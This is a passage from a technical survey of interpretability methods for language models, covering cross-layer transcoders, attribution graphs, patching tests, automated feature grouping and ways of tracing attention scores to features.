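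The study examines CLTs only in a preliminary analysis. In two open CLTs, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this and their other results suggest that the cross-layer connections may not match the original computation. However, a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers would also be unlike each of them, so the correlation alone does not show a mismatch.

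### Training costs and open releases

A CLT is larger than a set of PLTs mostly because it has more decoders. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so a set of PLTs needs 16 decoder matrices. A CLT needs 136, because each layer has one decoder for itself and one for every later layer. With 65,536 features per layer, the PLTs would have about 4 billion weights and the CLT about 20 billion, many times more than the model has.

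Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. They estimate about 3,844 hours for a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, partly because they assume three times as much training text.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open-source library in March 2026 for training CLTs, labelling their features automatically and tracing circuits. On eight H100s, training a CLT took about 5 hours for GPT-2 and about 17.5 hours (roughly 140 GPU-hours) for Llama 3.2 1B. Each CLT explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

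Storage is another obstacle, because training uses the activations of every layer over hundreds of millions of tokens. Draye and colleagues reduced the stored activations for Llama from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by saving each number with less precision and compressing the files. The lower precision introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Once few enough features are active, the library saves computation by looking up only their decoder vectors.

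Researchers can also use transcoders that others have trained. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used open PLTs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The open CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski checked were for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced open CLTs in August 2025, along with training code from the research group EleutherAI. The same post announced a new version of circuit-tracer, a free library for tracing circuits with transcoders.

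Open tools let other groups check the method on known circuits. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied a CLT to the same task of predicting a later year in GPT-2. The CLT revealed interpretable structure, but the circuit differed in some ways from the one earlier researchers had found in the original model. Goodfire suggests that sparse replacements may break a computation into different parts than the model does.

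## How is an attribution graph built and read?

The links between transcoder features are fixed, but each prompt activates only a tiny fraction of the features. An attribution graph shows which links matter for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the most likely next tokens. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another.

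### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

To build a graph, a researcher first runs the original model on the prompt and records every MLP output, every attention pattern and the factors by which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. The transcoder takes the residual stream from the same run as its input.

Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's output at every layer and token so that its errors don't build up. They do this by adding a constant equal to the MLP's actual output minus the output the features predict. If the MLP's output is (2, 5) and the features predict (2, 4), the constant is (0, 1). Each constant is an error node in the graph. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

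Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. On this one prompt, its activations and output exactly match those of the original model. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features follow the original model's steps. A transcoder with no active features would match just as well, because the error nodes would make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

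Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. Such text is unlike most of what the transcoder was trained on, which probably explains the large errors.

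### Computing the edges

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function. The input to a target feature $t$ is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t^\top P_\ell\, d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

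This is the CLT's virtual weight, the source's decoder vectors $d_s^{\,\ell}$ times the target's encoder vector $e_t$, except that it also includes the matrix $P_\ell$. This matrix sums all the linear paths from the source's position to the target's, through the residual stream and attention heads. Frozen normalisation contributes only fixed scale factors.

Suppose a "Texas" feature is active at the token "Dallas", and a "say Austin" feature, which promotes "Austin" as the next word, is active at the last token. Two heads connect these positions. One has an attention weight of 0.5, and its OV circuit turns each unit of "Texas" into 0.6 units along the encoder of "say Austin". For the other head, the numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. The virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. With two more sources, the input to "say Austin" might look like this:

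| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| "capital" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 1.00 |

The target's total input equals the sum of its incoming edges, so the only unexplained part is what comes from error nodes. However, a source's share of that input can differ from the fraction of the target's activation that would disappear without it. For example, if "say Austin" activates only when its input exceeds 1.5, and removing "Texas" leaves 1.3, the feature switches off completely.

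A single backward pass from a target node through the frozen model gives the edge weights from all earlier nodes to that target. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. To save time on long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far.

### Influence over several steps

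A feature can affect the output directly and through other features. Suppose the output "Austin" takes 0.75 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.25 directly from "Texas". The total influence of "Texas" is then

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.48 = 0.61.$$

To do this for every node at once, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares into a matrix $A$ (unrelated to the attention patterns that earlier formulas call $A$), with one row for each target and one column for each source. $A$ contains the one-step influences. Multiplying it by itself gives the two-step influences, since each entry of $A^2$ adds up the products of shares along all two-step paths. The total is

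$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

In the example, the output's row of $A$ contains 0.25 for "Texas" and 0.75 for "say Austin". Its row of $A^2$ contains 0.36 for "Texas", 0.30 for "capital" and 0.09 for the error node. No path to the output has more than two steps, so its row of $B$ is the sum of these two rows, with 0.61 for "Texas", 0.75 for "say Austin", 0.30 for "capital" and 0.09 for the error node. If a graph includes several possible next tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

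The shares come from absolute values, so influence has no sign. If one source contributes 3 and another −2, their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, although the net input is only 1. A node with high influence may therefore be suppressing the answer. A researcher has to check the signed edges to find out.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, up to 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the input to the node it feeds by that node's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total score. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a 500th of the edges.

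The table shows how different node thresholds change the graph for another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA". Completeness, defined below, measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still explains.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

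Ameisen and colleagues chose the defaults by hand to keep graphs to a manageable size. Pruning can remove steps that matter. In the Texas example, "say Austin" and "Texas" together account for 78% of the total influence of 1.75. Adding "capital" would raise that share to 95%, which exceeds the default threshold, so pruning drops it even though the answer depends on it. Real graphs have many more nodes, so dropping one rarely loses this much, but a feature's absence from a pruned graph is still weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

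Suppressed features are missing even from the full graph, because it includes only active features. If the model gave an answer because one feature switched another off, the graph won't show that cause unless a researcher suspects it and adds the inactive feature. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing pairs of similar prompts and looking for features active on only one prompt in a pair.

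### How much of the computation the graph explains

Any influence traced back from the output eventually reaches an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the fraction that reaches input tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}.$$

The completeness score is more lenient. For each node $n$, it takes the share of the input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares weighted by each node's influence $I_n$ on the output:

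$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n I_n\,(1-\varepsilon_n)}{\sum_n I_n},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the share from error nodes. Suppose a chain of five links leads from a token to the output, and each node takes 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from error nodes. Completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of the influence goes all the way back to the token.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". Each set of transcoders had 10 million features.

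| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer (CLT) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer (PLT) | 0.78 | 0.37 |

CLTs and PLTs explain each node's input about equally well, so the large gap in replacement scores is probably due to path length. The average path lengths from the capital-city analogy allow a rough check, giving 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for CLTs and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for PLTs. Both are close to the replacement scores in the table, although those scores come from a different prompt. Across the test prompts, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other choice of method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

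Researchers score a pruned graph by adding each deleted feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint post by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used this method to compare transcoders trained on GPT-2. They recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extras, because too much sparsity in training lowers the replacement score.

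A replacement that predicts the model's output better does not always give a better graph. Training a set of transcoders further on the model's output reduced the KL divergence from the original model from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Both scores measure only the local replacement model, so neither tests whether the original model uses the same steps as the graph.

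### Labelling features and grouping them

To read a graph, a researcher has to work out what its features respond to. Early-layer features often fire on particular words, and late-layer features often promote particular words, so both kinds are usually the easiest to label. To label the more abstract features in between, researchers look at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to.

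Feature labels based on sample texts can be wrong. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what followed it in the texts. The feature was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and they found the mistake only because arithmetic let them check the feature on every possible input.

A graph usually contains several features that do nearly the same thing on the prompt, and researchers group them into supernodes. These similar features arise partly because transcoders split general concepts into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

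Ideally, the features in a supernode promote each other, and their effects on later nodes have the same sign. Beyond that, the grouping depends on the question being asked. For example, a supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because only its response to his name matters on the prompt being studied.

The edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is a weighted average of the shares that members of $T$ receive from $S$:

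$$\frac{\sum_{t\in T} x_t \sum_{s\in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} x_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the fraction of feature $t$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. Suppose one feature takes all its input from outside, with a share of 0.6 from "Texas", while another takes half from outside, with a share of 0.2 from "Texas". The edge from "Texas" is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.47. The weighting reduces the importance of features that mostly repeat what the rest of the group is doing.

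### An invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised its acronym. The tokenizer marks capitals separately and treats "dag" as a single token, so the model has to assemble all three letters before it outputs anything.

The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in a different case or context. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, and all three features feed the same later features, so they form one supernode. The supernode for each word acts through attention heads to activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These two lead to "say DA_", and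 the letter features together lead to "say DAG" and the output.

Each group also has a direct edge to the output through attention heads alone. Other features respond to text inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, and also promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain because it takes attention patterns as given.

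### Constrained patching

To test the graph, the researchers changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as expected. This is harder with a CLT than with per-layer transcoders because each CLT feature writes to many layers, so simply changing all of its outputs during a run can count the same effect twice.

For example, suppose a feature writes 2 units at layer 2 and 2 more at layer 3, and in the original model layer 3 writes its units only because it reads those from layer 2. Removing the 2 units at layer 2 also makes layer 3 write 2 fewer. If a researcher then removes another 2 at layer 3, the total loss is 6 units instead of 4.

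Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers in advance. To multiply a feature's activation by $M$, the researcher sets the output at each layer $\ell$ in the range to

$$y^\ell + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\,\ell},$$

where $y^\ell$ is the MLP's original output. The model then runs normally from the end of the range, apart from its attention patterns, which stay frozen. With $M = 0$ in the example, each of the two layers loses exactly 2 units. Ameisen and colleagues usually use $M = -1$, which reverses the feature's contribution. An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond to the change. This includes more of the indirect effects, but errors build up because the researcher has to keep converting between activations and features.

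The range must end before the last layer, because fixing every MLP output would prevent later MLPs from responding. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" acts mainly through feature groups in layer 13 and later. Suppressing it should therefore have the most effect when the range ends before layer 13, and less as the range extends further and overrides those groups' responses.

Suppressing each word's supernode weakened the features for its letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph. The first result is weak evidence, because constrained patching with frozen attention almost guarantees that direct edges behave as the graph shows. Effects two or more steps away are a real test, because they have to pass through the original model's MLPs.

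Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" at their original strength barely changed the output, and "say _A" had a visible effect only at −5 times its original activation. This is partly because "say _A" contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and because it affects the output indirectly. For each supernode, the researchers chose the end of the range that gave the largest effect on the output. This probably makes the effects look stronger than a range fixed in advance would have, so the tests are better evidence for the direction of the links than for their size.

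Researchers doing this kind of work often steer features at several times their normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting them to zero would leave the rest running. But steering this strongly may also push the model into states it doesn't normally reach.

### The circuit-tracer library

According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), the circuit-tracer library handles every stage of this work except training the transcoders. It needs only one prompt, whereas earlier software required a dataset and a measure of performance on it. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already accounts for 95% of the probability. Users can also trace back from the difference between two logits.

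Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the *circuit-tracer* library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them when needed. This lets it run Gemma 2 2B on a free online graphics processor. Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the later version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model.

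Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap from Texas to California in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times the strength they had on the Oakland prompt. They used constrained patching on layers 16 to 21 instead of the library's default, iterative patching. The swap lowered the probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 30%.

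Users can run similar tests in a browser on Neuronpedia. Lin reports that suppressing "Texas" on the Dallas prompt led the model to answer "Albany", the capital of New York, while suppressing "capital" led it to answer "Texas". In both cases the model still carried out the step that Lin had not suppressed. Lin considers this fairly strong evidence for the circuit, but not proof.

### Labelling and grouping automatically

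Tracing takes little human effort, but grouping and labelling the features of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or by their edges, but found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed.

Two features can have the same causes but opposite effects, and if they are grouped into one supernode, the effects of suppressing them can cancel out. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, 2026) therefore measures how similar two features' sources are and how similar their effects on the output are, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.72. Similarities of 0.9 and −0.8 give zero, so the score provides no reason to group those features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026)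 reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and builds graphs directly from neurons, without transcoders.

Another approach tests each feature on new text. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) have a language model write short prompts related to the original one. They then group features that respond to these prompts in similar ways into supernodes. For example, a feature that fires on "Texas" in every sentence that mentions the state would join a "Texas" supernode. They compared their supernodes with random groups but not with supernodes from other methods, and tested only two-step factual questions on one model. They adjusted the cut-offs on pilot examples without measuring how much the cut-offs affect the results.

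The simplest method is to give the feature descriptions to a language model and ask it to sort them into groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini on graphs from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones.

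They compared the results with human annotations of 15 graphs in two tests. In the feature test, a language model reads a description of a supernode and has to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to it. In the text test, the model has to pick which five of ten passages activate a member of the supernode.

| Grouping | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
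| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic method sorts features by their descriptions, and the feature test checks whether the descriptions in a group fit together, so the automatic groups' lead on that test doesn't show that they are better. People also group features by their role in the graph, which the descriptions may not mention. The automatic and human groups scored about the same on the text test, which depends less directly on the descriptions.

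Patel and colleagues also ran the method on 100 two-step questions about capitals. The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the right features but the method didn't group them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Switching these supernodes off generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, which is better evidence than the labels alone.

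The cost was about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features. At that price, researchers can search for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. They then reviewed the ten highest-rated graphs themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water.

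The method does not use the graph's edges, or the layer and token at which each feature is active. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had found by hand.

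## How is attention traced back to features?

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, and on some prompts those patterns are most of what needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the output. The edge shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that word.

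The problem is more serious for multiple-choice questions. Given the question "In what year did World War II end?" and the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B", and the graph has an edge from the "B" token to the answer "B". If the model had wrongly answered "C", the graph would have the same kind of edge from "C" to "C", so it doesn't show how the model selected the correct option.

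In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) revisited both prompts using a method for explaining the attention scores themselves.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Before softmax, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j$, leaving out a constant scale factor. An SAE writes each of the two stream vectors as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

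$$h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j = \sum_m\sum_n f_m(h_i)\, f_n(h_j)\,\big(d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n\big) + \text{terms with the constants and errors}.$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the attending position (the query side) with one at the attended position (the key side). The number in brackets is how strongly the head matches the two features.

In the made-up example below, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Each cell is the product of the query feature's activation, the key feature's activation and the strength of the match between the two features.

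| Query feature at "Aunt" | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (activation 3) | Key feature "first name" (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Title before a name" (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

The score is 4.4, and most of it comes from matching "Aunt" with "name of an aunt or uncle".

The attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions, because softmax compares them all. Suppose the text also mentions Tom, who is not an uncle. The "first name" column gives his name a score of 1.4. If these were the only two positions, "Sally" would get 95% of the attention. If Tom were an uncle too, both names would score 4.4 and "Sally" would get half, even though the table for "Sally" would not change. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have to look through those terms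 by hand to find which competing positions matter.

Position also affects the score. Many current models rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position, so the score can change with the distance between the two tokens.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use these terms, a researcher has to know which heads carried a given edge of the graph. This is hard to compute with transcoders, because the two features the edge connects may be several layers apart and the information can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path across three layers can use one head or none in each layer, which allows 13³ = 2,197 combinations.

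Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in sequence. The attention part of an edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is a sum with one term per head:

$$\sum_{r} a_s\, a_t\, A^{(r)}_{ts}\; d_t^\top W_O^{(r)} W_V^{(r)} d_s,$$

where $r$ numbers the heads, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations, and $A^{(r)}_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. They call each term a head loading. The researcher picks the heads with the largest loadings and inspects their feature pairs.

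Without transcoders, edges through the MLPs may again hold only for the prompt being traced. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the alternatives they tried, which replace parts of the model with sparse substitutes, accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graph.

### What the feature pairs showed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the last token combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose 3 to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only their QK circuits. The heads could still copy "Sally", but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers probably needed so many heads because others take over when some stop attending. When they froze the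 attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

Other heads carry information about the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Unlike a standard previous-token head, these heads depend on the words, mainly matching "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. Position presumably matters too, since a name should match the title directly before it, but the analysis left position out.

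A single attention score can also combine independent feature matches. When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", the "Mary" feature matched the "token after Mary" feature, and the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature matched itself. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak, so no single shared property explains the score.

On the French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), a limited set of heads turned "small" into "large". Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are close in meaning to "petit".

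For the World War II question, the heads attend to option B because its tokens carry "correct answer" features. These match query features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also match the constant part of the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even when nobody has asked a question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the results support this account. But they couldn't work out how the model computed "correct answer". The graph shows inputs from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the war's mention in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

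In another case, the model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It outputs "Yes", or "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". One set of heads attends from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Kamath and colleagues, who call these concordance and discordance heads, had expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it did.

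Weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature in these heads' queries moved attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to check "18+5=23", where a feature for numbers spaced five apart interacts with the "5". It is still unclear what information at "banana" the heads convert into a verdict.

These interventions are good evidence that the pairs affect where the model attends. But they cover a handful of prompts in one model, and the researchers picked the prompts.

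Researchers can also make heads easier to trace by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, then explained individual attention links by splitting the queries and keys into features. These explanations apply to the retrained model, which may not work the way the original did.

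### Tracing with fewer terms

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so a dictionary of 16,000 features gives each head 256 million possible pairs. On a single prompt only the active features count, but 100 at each of two positions still give 10,000 pairs per head. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a matrix of feature pairs for each head to find features that specialise in attending or in being attended to.

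A head's QK matrix offers a shorter list. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one query direction $u_k$, one key direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$. The score becomes

$$h_i^\top W_{QK} h_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(h_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot h_j),$$

which has at most 64 terms per head in GPT-2 small. Researchers don't have to train a dictionary to use it.

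Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that few of these terms matter at once. They discarded the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less and kept the rest. If the terms were 3, 2, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6, they would discard the last three, which add up to −0.5, and keep 3 and 2. On indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, they usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

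A short list of terms is more useful if it appears only when the head is detecting something. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a toy model with known features and found that an attention score split into a few terms only when at least one pair of features that the head detects was present.

Franco and Crovella (2025) built on this in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* with a tracing method called ACC. When a head attends to a token, ACC looks for small sets of earlier components and directions such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written along those directions. It then repeats the search for the heads it finds. This takes one run of the model and no replacement inputs. According to their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where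 they do?*, ACC also found signals that make heads attend to the first token, which heads often do when there is nothing useful to copy.

To keep the search simple, ACC replaces softmax with a linear measure, the chosen token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. This measure can give credit to signals that barely affect the attention weight. Suppose the chosen token scores 4 and two others score 3 and −5. Lowering either of the others by 2 raises the measure by 1. But lowering the 3 raises the attention weight from 0.73 to 0.95, while lowering the −5 barely changes it.

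*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrected this in a successor called ACC++. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the true attention weight, estimated with integrated gradients, and removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. The table gives average circuit sizes for the indirect-object task.

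| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

A smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate. Franco and colleagues also ablated some of the signals, which often affected task performance even though it barely changed the residual stream.

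A language model wrote a description of each signal based on texts where the signal was strong. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fit those texts reliably better than random ones, which is a lenient test. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

The descriptions help explain why the circuits in GPT-2 small form two groups, depending on which name comes first in the prompt. When the correct name comes second, several heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and a name mover attends to it because of that mark. When the correct name comes first, the same name mover relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small tracks whether a name came before or after "and".

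The circuits for Pythia depended more on wording than on name order. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but partly different signals. The circuits for related languages were more alike, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so when Franco and colleagues used it on the Dallas prompt in Gemma, it couldn't explain any step that an MLP performs. It is also limited to perpendicular directions because it uses singular vectors, whereas a model's features may overlap.

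### Comparing matches with mismatches

If a researcher already suspects what a head looks for, a comparison of keys can find the responsible directions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect a head's queries $q$ together with keys $k$ that match them in some property and keys that don't. They average the products $qk^\top$ over each group and subtract:

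$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}\big].$$

Suppose the query for "fruit" is (2, 1), the key for a fruit is (1, 1) and the key for an animal is (−1, 1). Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second coordinate of the keys is the same for both items, so it cancels. An SVD of the result gives one query direction, along (2, 1), and one key direction, along (1, 0). With real data, Lee and colleagues count how many directions account for 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$.

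The first test of the method used single heads trained to match two known properties. The method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had room for both properties. When it didn't, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the method's count was wrong.

They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or vehicles. Each of five categories needed only one direction. The design may partly explain this, because when all the queries in a comparison ask for fruit, they are nearly identical, and a single query always gives one direction. Swapping two tokens' coordinates along the five directions moved much of the attention from one token to the other, far more than swapping along five random directions did. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use something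 the method missed.

Other prompts stated which box held which object ("the jam is in box Z") and then asked where one of them was. Heads matched the right box by its place in the list, using two or three directions, and by the object itself, using nine or ten. Swapping both sets of directions moved most of the attention. When Lee and colleagues divided the scores between the two properties, part of each score remained unexplained. The main limitation is that a researcher has to choose the property in advance.

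### What a head does on ordinary text

All these methods explain a head on selected prompts, and the head may do other things on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining heads over a broad sample of text. A user picks a head, looks at where it attends in many passages and checks whether its queries, keys and outputs fall into clusters. The user can then split individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The researchers used the tool on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku and published a version covering all heads of Gemma 3 1B.

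One induction head matches on sound. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. It then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies a word.

Another head was known to help measure line width. It also links the two halves of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Its activations form three clusters, one for each behaviour. Single examples suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A list of feature pairs can therefore be correct on several examples and suggest the wrong general rule.

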